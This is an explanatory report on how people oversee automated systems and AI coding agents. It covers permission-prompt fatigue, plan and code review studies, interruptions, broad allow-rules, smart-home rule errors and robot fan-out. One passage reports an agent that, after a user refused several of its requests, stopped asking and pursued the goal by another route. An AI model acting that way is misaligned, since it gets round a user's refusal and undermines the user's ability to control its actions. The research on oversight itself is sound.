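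| A live interruption | She stops the agent because it is copying phone numbers into the wrong column | 1, or 2 if she also fixes the column herself |
| The finished work | She finds duplicate customers and removes them | 2 |

All four look easy only because the levels leave out the work of understanding what the agent is doing. If the agent needs a person's approval for every action, that person is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense and has to read every request, even though only refusals count as interventions.

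People who approve each step of an agent's work can have a lot to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a typical session, the user writes about four prompts, and each prompt leads to an average of ten actions and 2,400 words of output. That is roughly 40 actions and 9,600 words per session. Reading the words would take 40 minutes at 240 words a minute.

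Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. These figures are approximate because an AI model classified the decisions from transcripts. Most requests to approve a single action concern how to do something, so users have to review the kind of decision they have largely left to the agent.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

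Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention to approval requests as the requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

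In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that one. Users refuse about 30, so almost all of their refusals would concern harmless commands, perhaps because they preferred another approach. The experiment is useful because the approval rate can't show whether users would refuse the dangerous command.

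Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so it is less clear whether they became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones as the sessions went on, or only more reluctant to refuse anything. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, their sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.93 early in a session to 0.24 after 50 prompts, when they could barely tell the two kinds of command apart. If their refusals of harmless prompts fell from 3% to 0.5% over the same period, their sensitivity stayed at 0.93 and only their reluctance to refuse increased.

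The test setting probably lowered the rate at which testers caught dangerous commands. They were not working on their own projects and may reasonably have assumed that no command could do real damage. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case part of the decline reflects which testers got that far. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why automated checks would replace most of the prompts. Therefore, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often professionals would catch a dangerous command in their own code.

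But developers describe a similar decline in their own work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

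They don't treat all requests alike. Some 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. A dangerous command might therefore get more attention in real work than in the experiment, if the user can recognise it as dangerous.

Users often can't tell what they are approving, because prompts typically show a command and not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The reports are not a random sample of agent use, so they can't show how common such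 problems are.

Frequent prompts and uninformative prompts probably make each other worse. A user who can't judge a request has little reason to read it, and a user who has stopped reading requests won't notice a clear one. Users may then be tempted to switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

### Do people judge plans better than actions?

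Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. A plan may take longer to read than a command, so people seem willing to make an effort when it can change the result.

But plans and permission prompts differ in much more than effort. A plan comes once or a few times per task, usually in plain language, when the user has nothing else to do. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it. A developer may reject a sound plan because she wants a different design or has just thought of another requirement. Most permission prompts don't offer this choice because the command is a small step towards something she has already asked for. A high rejection rate for plans is therefore weak evidence that people find the errors in them.

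An experiment on planning was less encouraging. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked 248 people to complete six everyday tasks with an agent, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, in a simulation. Half of the participants could edit the agent's plan before it started. Half could check each step as the agent carried it out, and approve it, comment on it or specify a different action. This produced four groups, including one that could do both and one that could do neither. The table shows how often the agent reached a correct result:

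| Task | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency (the plan put two transactions into one step) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (the plan was correct) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Organising a trip to Japan (the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

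The differences between the averages are not statistically clear, but the differences for the three tasks are. People helped when the error occurred at the stage they controlled. Editing the plan corrected a few currency exchanges, and checking the steps corrected some of the trips. When the plan for the alarms was already correct, editing it made the results worse. The insurance reviewer also makes results worse when she overturns correct decisions.

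People who could edit the plan reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Checking the steps affected the ratings for effort and performance, and people who did both had a higher workload overall. They needed about ten minutes longer for a study meant to take 30.

People who worked on a plan did not become better at judging whether to trust it, although He and colleagues had expected them to. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time. Of the people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Taking part also made no clear difference to people's general trust in the agent. The flawed plans looked plausible, and the participants had no independent way to test them.

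The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those in use today, so the success rates are out of date. The pattern may still hold, because a better agent produces fewer flawed plans for people to fix and more correct ones for them to spoil. Involving users in planning is probably worth the effort only if they contribute something the agent doesn't know, such as which customers have asked the shop to delete their data.

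### Checking the finished work

A user who lets the agent run can put all her effort into checking the result. To test how well this works, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The programmers had to run the checks before handing in their work, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

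The programmers resolved 28 of the 71 usable tasks that had a hidden defect (39%). In one of these tasks, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this. A programmer who enters a $50 charge and a $50 refund sees the error at once, because the code returns 50 instead of 0.

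Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the programmers got in the 43 tasks where the defect remained:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The programmer ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| She checked in a general way, for example by asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| She tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| She produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
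| She recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Most of the programmers who missed a defect had therefore made some extra effort to find one, and an employer who counted their checks would have thought them conscientious. But they usually lacked a hypothesis about what might be wrong. Forming one is the kind of orientation that Herrmann places before the intervention. Programmers who rated their Python skills higher did better. Beginners resolved 17% of defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

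In 79% of the cases where the programmers missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had missed a defect, at least when comparing one person's tasks. The 16 programmers who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves almost one point more thorough, on average, on the task where they caught it.

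Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect. When they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. In a seven-hour day, a reviewer has time for 72 tasks at the faster pace but only 38 at the slower one. A manager who rewards speed, or who treats pauses in typing as idleness, may therefore discourage the behaviour that finds defects.

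A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so this is weak evidence. Over the whole experiment, programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one.

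Feedback may work better. After the first three tasks, the programmers saw which of their solutions were correct, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second round, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice could explain part of the improvement, and one participant suspected a trap after seeing the results. The tasks were short and artificial, and some programmers said they would have checked more carefully if more had been at stake.

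People can also check an agent's work partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 39 of 48 participants preferred confirming at selected intermediate points to confirming only at the end. Tasks also took less time in total this way. One participant said that with a single check at the end, she didn't know which step to look at when something was wrong. An early check leaves fewer steps to search, and an error found at step 3 can be fixed before it affects steps 4 to 20.

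### Interrupting instead of approving

As users of Claude Code gain experience, they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts to when it stops, and the share of turns that users interrupt rises from about 5% to about 9%.

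Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent but step in only when they need to, as Schmidt and Herrmann recommend for automation in general. The news site The Decoder, however, wrote in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but rises by only four interruptions per 100 turns.

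The increase has other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for each action, so new users had less reason to interrupt, and part of the increase may come from users discovering that they could turn approvals off. Within Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interruptions may therefore increase as users gain experience and decrease as agents become more capable.

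Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of interruptions, users stopped the agent to supply missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how often users would stop a dangerous action.

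An agent is harder to watch the longer it works. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which almost anyone can follow. But in January 2026, about one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, well beyond the first half hour, when people's ability to detect rare signals falls most steeply. Users who keep watching such a turn are in much the same position as the driver of a partly automated car.

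An agent can also stop and ask a question, much as a car issues a takeover request. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. These questions spare the user from watching for every ambiguity. But like a car's takeover request, they can't alert the user to a problem the system hasn't detected.

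### How developers divide their attention

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them very frequent users of agents, and found four kinds of supervision. The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common three of them are:

| When | What developers do | Share in the survey |
|---|---|---|
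| Before the task | Write standing instructions, describe the project, forbid certain actions | 50% set limits in advance |
| During planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts, write a crucial piece of code themselves | No figure |
| While the agent works | Look at its log or reasoning, pause or stop it | 69% interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary |
| Afterwards | Read the changes, run tests, ask for corrections | 52% check the result once the agent has finished |

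Respondents could choose several answers, and 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise found that developers rarely watched an agent live and mostly glanced at its log when they did. A developer can stop an agent now and then without following everything it does, so these findings are consistent with the 69% who interrupt. Several developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

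Developers' work before the task helps explain why they watch so little. Those who split a job into small parts get short runs and results they can test separately. They also make more of the decisions themselves before the agent can get them wrong. This lets them spend effort when they choose to, rather than when the agent interrupts them. But the planning is demanding. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they struggled to know how much detail an agent needed, and that they often spelled out things that seemed obvious, such as which programming language to use. Limits set in advance save attention only if they settle decisions that would otherwise come up later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants mostly chose rules that told the agent to ask them again.

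Interrupting an agent can be less efficient than it looks. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that giving the right information to an agent that had gone off course didn't fix the problem, so she had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Stopping the agent is at level 1, but writing a better prompt takes much more planning. If she waits until the end, each correction may change other parts of the code, and she has to review it all again.

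Developers described supervising the agent mostly after it had finished, when they relied on shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the changes for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when they knew little about a programming language or library. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of code, and for a prototype the shortcuts may be sensible. But developers who trust the agent with unfamiliar languages or libraries do the least checking where their own knowledge is weakest, and tests can miss hidden defects, as they did in *Looks Fine to Me*.

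Developers vary their effort with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code for a large shared system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. In the survey, 70% said they supervise more closely when the work is important or risky. But time pressure can override this. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they had three hours to deliver something, and they read none of the code and only tested that it worked. Fatigue, lack of time or too much information also lead 42% of respondents to sometimes skip the agent's account of its reasoning.

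These studies have clear limits. Of the 17 developers in the earlier one, 12 worked for the same large technology company, and the tasks were fairly small. Both studies rely on developers' own accounts, which may overstate how careful they are. In both, though, developers concentrate on a few points where they expect their attention to matter and let most individual actions pass.

Even when a user rightly refuses an agent's command, she may have to check what the agent does next. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests from an agent, it stopped asking and carried on by another route. Agents often look for an alternative when a user blocks an action, which helps if she objected only to that command. If she objected to the goal behind it, she has to notice the new route and refuse again. In a warehouse system, by contrast, a refused order stays refused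 until the software re-evaluates it.

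## Is changing a rule or threshold harder than correcting one result?

A user who has refused the same command from a coding agent five times can refuse it a sixth time or write a rule that forbids it. Herrmann's ranking puts the refusal at level 1 and a temporary rule at level 3, 4 or 5, because the user has to anticipate what the automation will do with the rule. Experiments with home automation suggest that people find this difficult, although changing a number seems much easier than adding a condition.

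### What a person has to foresee

Suppose a nurse is looking after a patient with chronic lung disease, whose blood oxygen is normally around 89%. The monitor sounds an alarm below 90%, and it has gone off 40 times in one night. (These figures are invented.) She can silence each alarm, or she can lower the threshold to 86%. If she lowers it, she has to think about future readings.

The new threshold applies to all of this patient's later readings, including any that might have warned of pneumonia. If the monitor stores the threshold for the bed rather than the patient, it will also apply to the next person in that bed. Someone whose oxygen is normally 97% could drop by ten percentage points without setting off an alarm. Herrmann and colleagues give a less serious example from a smart home. A teenager sets the blinds to stay down until 2 pm to sleep in, and if the change covers the whole house,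 everyone who relies on daylight to wake up will oversleep.

The good and bad effects of changing a threshold may also appear at different times. The nurse notices the same night that the room is quieter, but she may learn much later, or never, that an alarm should have sounded and didn't, so a threshold that is too low can seem to work well for weeks. When she silences a single alarm, by contrast, she can look at the patient and see at once whether she was right.

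Changing a rule or threshold can also unexpectedly alter the effects of other rules. If the hospital's software pages a doctor after three oxygen alarms in an hour, the lower threshold will make those pages rarer, although nobody has changed the paging rule. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might interact this way, and 20 rules form 190.

### Mistakes in writing rules

Many smart-home systems let residents write rules of the form "if this happens, then do that", which researchers call trigger-action programming. These rules usually stay in force until someone deletes them, so writing one is a reconfiguration, not an intervention. But the resident has to anticipate much the same things as someone who changes a rule for a week, and researchers can count the mistakes residents make.

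Simple rules cause little trouble. In an earlier study by Ur and colleagues, people wrote about 80% of the requested rules correctly. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, looked at situations that are easier to get wrong. They asked 42 people, about half of them without programming experience, to write rules for five situations. Three of these produced revealing mistakes:

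| What the home should do | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email if someone moves about the house while everyone is at work | The rule had no time limit, so it would also send emails when the family was at home | 8 of 42 people |
| Send an email on days when the resident gets to work by 9:00 | The rule worked only if she arrived at the instant the clock turned 9:00 | 21 of 42 people |
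| Heat the house when it is below 40°F outside, and otherwise keep the heating off | Nothing turned the heating off again | 33 people wrote the rule that turns it on, but only 6 also wrote the one that turns it off |

The 9:00 mistake comes from confusing events with states. An event happens at one instant, like a doorbell ringing, while a state lasts, like rain. Two events almost never happen at the same instant, so a rule that requires both will hardly ever run. The resident needs to combine an event with a state, for example "when it turns 9:00 and I am at work". Only 12 people wrote a rule that would work.

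When Huang and Cakmak showed 42 people a rule that sets the thermostat when it is snowing, 15 thought the heating would turn off by itself when the snow stopped, probably because they expected the system to undo its own action. Interventions in Herrmann's sense end by themselves, so an interface that limits how long a change lasts would match what these people expect.

The rates depend partly on the wording of the tasks. The participants were also carrying out someone else's wishes in an imaginary home. Huang and Cakmak suspect that some participants who left out the time limit were thinking of ordinary burglar alarms, which people switch off when they come home.

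People also have trouble predicting what a finished rule will do. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) sorted faults in trigger-action rules into ten classes, involving timing, control flow and users' false expectations, and showed 153 people a series of rules, half of them faulty. For most classes, people predicted a rule's behaviour less accurately when it contained the fault. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, a survey of 447 people, more than 90% wrote a suitable policy for some scenarios and nobody did for others. An average error rate for writing rules therefore means little without a description of the rules.

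Better wording may prevent some of the confusion. Zancanaro et al. (2022) found some evidence that people got better at spotting wrong rules after reading how the system evaluates them, and that using "when" for events and "while" for states made the difference between the two clearer. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, however, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) still describe the confusion as common among people who don't program.

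### Repairing a rule that almost works

People who change a rule usually start with an existing one that works most of the time. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) put 30 people in a simulated house with five such sets of rules. Each participant experienced the rules failing in the simulation, for example when a blind opened while it was dark outside, and then tried to repair them. Ten participants had only an ordinary rule editor.

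In one task, a light came on too late in winter, and the fix was to change the time in the rule. Five of the ten people with the ordinary editor got it completely right. The other four tasks required an extra condition or a new rule, and no more than two of the ten fully solved any of them. Herrmann puts changes to thresholds and changes to rules at the same level, but this result suggests they should be separate. The groups were small and only one task involved changing a number, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

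These ten people spent an average of just under five minutes on each task, so the difficulty showed more in their results than in their time. In 21 of their 50 attempts, they misunderstood the parts of a rule, and none of those 21 attempts was a full repair. Some added "while the clock is 10 pm" to a rule, hoping it would also run at 10 pm, but the condition stopped the rule from running at almost any other time.

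Others misjudged how rules work together. To keep the blind shut at night, some people added a rule that closed it at 10 pm. They treated the new rule as if it cancelled the original one, which could still open the blind afterwards. People made mistakes about how rules interact in seven of the 50 attempts.

Programming experience helped a little overall, but it could also get in the way. Seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up on fixing a garage door that sometimes stayed open. They gave up because they wanted to write a loop that would keep checking a sensor, which the system didn't allow. A single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting anything would have solved the problem.

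Zhang and colleagues did not compare these repairs with closing the blind or the garage door by hand, which hardly anyone would get wrong. The experiment therefore suggests that changing a rule is harder than correcting one result, but it can't show how much more mental effort changing a rule takes.

### Permission rules for coding agents

Many programmers who use AI agents have recently begun to write rules for them. Claude Code users can write "allow-rules", which list commands the agent may run without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands by June 2026, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Shell commands can do almost anything the user can do on the computer, including deleting files.

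Many of these rules allow far more than the people who wrote them probably had in mind. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and that another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever program the agent gives it. A user who allows Python because she is tired of approving a harmless test script has also allowed the agent to run a program that erases her project.

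Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% refer to all active users or only to those who have written a rule. They add up to 48%, close enough to 49.5% that they probably refer to all users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; if not, about half did.

Broad rules are tempting because they take less thought and remove more approval prompts. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests in a session, 30 of them to run Python, including 10 to run the test script. A rule that allows all Python removes 30 prompts, while a rule for the script alone removes only 10 and requires the user to work out exactly how to describe the command. She sees the benefit of the broader rule within minutes, but any harm from it may never happen. If she would have approved nearly every prompt anyway, she may reasonably feel that she is giving up little protection.

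Herrmann's ranking reflects how much planning a good rule requires. An interface that makes rules quick to write doesn't make their consequences easier to foresee. But these users could skip the planning and write a rule in seconds, so a bad rule may take less effort than a series of careful corrections.

A rule can also have consequences long after someone sets it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions in place of the user, suspends any allow-rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. But the rule stays in the settings file and applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who has forgotten the rule may be surprised, months later, when the agent runs a risky command without asking.

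### When does a rule repay the effort?

Changing a rule takes more effort than correcting one result, but one change can replace many corrections. Suppose a clerk reduces five ice-cream orders a day because the weather has turned cold, and each correction takes a minute. She could instead spend 45 minutes writing and testing a rule that halves these orders whenever the forecast is below 15°C, and then a minute a day watching it. The rule would save her four minutes a day, so it would make up for its setup time after 45/4, or about 11, working days. In general, the number of days is the setup time divided by the time saved each day, after subtracting the time spent watching the rule.

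Now suppose that one customer is a hospital kitchen, which buys the same amount of ice cream all year. The clerk didn't think of it, and the rule halves its order too. She spends an hour tracing the shortage and putting it right. The table shows how this and some other problems alter the sum:

| What happens | Time invested | Saved per day | Pays off after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule works as planned | 45 min | 4 min | 11 days |
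| The first version fails and she has to start again | 90 min | 4 min | 23 days |
| The rule misses two of the five orders, which she still corrects by hand | 45 min | 2 min | 23 days |
| One side effect takes an hour to put right | 105 min | 4 min | 26 days |
| A side effect takes 30 minutes to put right every ten days | 45 min | 1 min | 45 days |
| A side effect takes 40 minutes to put right every ten days | 45 min | 0 min | Never |

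One unforeseen customer more than doubles the time until the rule has saved more time than it took, and a small recurring problem can cancel the benefit. The table also leaves out the cost of the error. If the clerk earns €30 an hour, the rule saves €2 of her time a day, so it would take 1,000 working days to make up for one lost contract worth €2,000.

How long she needs the rule matters just as much. If the cold spell lasts five working days, the rule saves 20 minutes but requires 45 minutes of work, so she should correct the orders by hand. With 50 orders a day instead of five, the rule would make up for that work on the first day. The temporary rules Herrmann describes at levels 3 and 5 are therefore worthwhile mainly when there are many similar cases or the rule is very quick to write.

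One advantage of a rule that the sum doesn't capture is that the clerk can write it on a quiet afternoon. Corrections interrupt her whenever an order comes in, and she may forget one when she is busy. The rule treats every order the same way, which helps if the rule is right but repeats the mistake if it is wrong.

### Trying the change on past cases

The clerk could have found the problem with the hospital kitchen's order before the kitchen ran short by testing her rule on last winter's orders. This is exploration, level 4 in Herrmann's ranking. She runs the new rule on old orders without sending anything, then reads a list of every order it would have changed. If the rule would have changed 60 of 9,000 orders, she has only those 60 to check, including the hospital's.

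Exploring takes more effort than just changing the rule, but it may save effort over a month. If the test takes her 20 minutes and prevents the hour of repair work, she recovers the time she spent on the rule after about 16 days (65/4) instead of 26.

Past cases are a weaker test of a new threshold when the event is rare. Suppose an operator tests a new warning threshold on eight past pump failures and finds that it would have caught all of them. A threshold that misses 31% of failures would still catch eight in a row about one time in 20 (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), so she can't rule out a miss rate that high. If it had caught all of 100 past failures, she could rule out a miss rate much above 3%. A nurse who changes an alarm threshold has the same problem, since she may see hundreds of false alarms for every real emergency.

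People may also skip the test even when it is available. Twenty participants in the simulated house had software that proposed repairs and could display what each repair would have done in the past. They consulted this display in only 9 of 100 attempts, although the interviewers had shown them how it could help. The display may have been tiring to read because Zhang and colleagues had included every device that might be relevant.

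Two other tools had more encouraging results. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) tested a tool that points out possible problems in a set of rules and lets users simulate the rules step by step. It helped people find and understand problems, although only 15 people took part. *Supporting end-user debugging of trigger-action rules for IoT applications* (Manca, Paternò and colleagues, 2019) found that people identified and corrected mistakes more accurately with a tool that simulates situations and detects conflicts between rules.

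Software can also do part of the exploring. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes a system that converts a resident's request into commands and tests them on simulated copies of her devices. It revises commands that fail, typically for three to five rounds, and involves the resident only if errors remain or she wants something different. In *SmartHomeSecure* (2026), three of four language models detected the errors researchers had planted in all 100 smart-home configuration files.

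Such checks are good at finding commands that don't work, but a working rule can still fail to do what the resident wanted. AI models also make some of the same mistakes as people. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated homes, classified the errors of four models. Missing conditions in automations, such as a time limit, made up between 4% and 22% of them. The resident therefore still has to read the proposed rule and check it for missing conditions.

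Reading a proposed rule is easier than writing one, but it introduces new mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their repair software, each with ten people. Among those who misunderstood the parts of a rule, 14 of 23 attempts succeeded completely with one version and 12 of 20 with the other, compared with none of 21 without the software. But people misread the text, for example taking "above" for "below", in 28 of 50 attempts with one version and 18 of 50 with the other, compared with one attempt when they wrote the rules themselves.

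### When to change the system for good

If a household presses the party button on its heating system several times a week all year, the system needs a new default, as does an office coffee machine whose users all turn the knob the same way. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the heating button can then do the opposite, for example turn the heating down early on the occasional quiet night.

Herrmann doesn't say how many repetitions justify a change, but the break-even calculation gives a rough answer. The clerk should change the system if she expects to keep making the same correction past the break-even point. To judge this, she needs a record of past interventions and the reasons for them. Herrmann suggests that the system could propose the change, or users could make small adjustments themselves and pass larger ones to technical experts. In each case, he wants people to make the final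 decision.

However, frequent corrections aren't always right. The car-parts merchants who overrode their decision tool reduced the retailer's profits, and a system that learned from those overrides would have made the losses permanent. An employer should check whether corrections improved results before turning them into a rule.

A lack of corrections doesn't prove that the automation is working correctly either. One version of Zhang and colleagues' software inferred what was wrong from moments when people reversed an automatic action, such as closing a blind that had just opened. It gave no clear benefit in the two tasks where a garage door or an entrance gate stayed open without anyone noticing at the time. People did clearly better on those tasks with the other version, which asked them to review the home's history and mark what should have happened, but they took an average of 11 minutes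 per task instead of six.

Sometimes no single person can see the pattern in a system's errors. In one of Herrmann's examples, a system wrongly suspects people with dual citizenship of benefit fraud. Each official may reject only a few of these suspicions a year and regard them as exceptions, so the common cause becomes visible only when someone compares the whole office's records.

Changing a rule can also involve more people than correcting one result. Herrmann and colleagues describe a floor sensor that calls for help when an elderly person falls but can mistake visiting grandchildren rolling on the floor for an accident. For one visit, it is enough to pause the sensor until the person is alone again. If false alarms are frequent, a relative may have to negotiate a new procedure with the company that responds to them.

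People who can't change a system may refuse to use it, even if it is better than they are. Participants in the three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. In one task, described in Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, they predicted students' percentile ranks. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were better as a result. Being able to modify the forecasts even slightly was enough, and a later replication also found the effect.

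These participants adjusted individual forecasts, not the rules behind them, so the studies can't show how people would use the power to change a rule. But they suggest that people don't need much control to accept an automated system. A hospital could, for example, let nurses move an alarm threshold by two percentage points for one patient during one shift, and leave larger changes to a specialist. The nurses would have some influence over the alarms, and a mistake would affect only that patient and end with the shift.

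## How many AI processes can one person supervise at once?

A nurse who has set the right alarm threshold for one patient may have seven other monitors to listen for. If the patients' conditions are unrelated, each alarm takes as much thought as it would on its own, but two may sound at once. Level 6 of Herrmann's ranking instead covers cases where an intervention in one process affects another. For example, if the ward has only one spare ventilator, connecting it to one patient limits what the nurse can do for the next.

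Independent processes share only their supervisor's attention. The number one person can supervise therefore depends largely on time, and robotics researchers have a formula for it.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. Suppose a cleaning robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs a minute of help. It takes up one minute in ten of the operator's time, so she has time for ten such robots:

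fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10

During the 9 minutes the first robot runs alone, she can help nine others. The "plus one" is the first robot itself. A car that someone drives by hand has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

Ten is a best case. The operator would never rest, and each robot would have to stop just as she finished with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the formula for drones:

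fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits a minute before the operator gets to it, the number she can supervise at once, called fan-out, falls from 10 to 9/(1 + 1) + 1, or 5.5. A robot may wait because the operator is helping another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the time she needs to reorient herself as part of the interaction, because they couldn't tell from mouse movements when someone had remembered what a drone was doing. If reorientation lengthens each interaction by half a minute, fan-out falls again, to 4.6.

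The revised formula arguably counts the same minutes twice. It adds the time one robot waits in a queue to the interaction time, but the operator is busy with another robot during that wait. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction, but the double counting could make that limit too low.

Neglect time can also be a misleading measure. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A longer neglect time also doesn't always help the operator. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run alone for hours, but the operator gains nothing if writing those instructions takes most of the day.

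### Experiments with robots and drones

To test the original formula, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, held races in which groups of eight people searched simulated mazes for ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were making progress at any moment. The robots differed in intelligence but had the same controls:

| Robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, and a screen too small for the maze |
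|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for its goal and stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route round the obstacles it can see | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

One person could keep between one and nine robots going, depending on the robot, the maze and the screen, so a figure from one job is a poor guide to another. With a small screen, people had to scroll to find the robots, so they could keep fewer going even though the robots were equally capable.

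Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it stopped. These times were much too long, because in practice people redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end, and gave them short, safe goals when they didn't trust them to find their own way. Motivation also mattered. In early trials without prizes, some people supervised fewer robots than they seemed able to. People would probably watch real robots more closely, since the simulated ones never crashed or fell down a hole.

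Cummings and Mitchell studied a task with more at stake for each machine. Twelve people, most of them with pilot experience, each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew planned routes, and the operators had to revise the plans when threats or targets changed. Each operator had one of four kinds of software: a table of times, a visual timeline, a timeline that also recommended ways to avoid busy periods, or a timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

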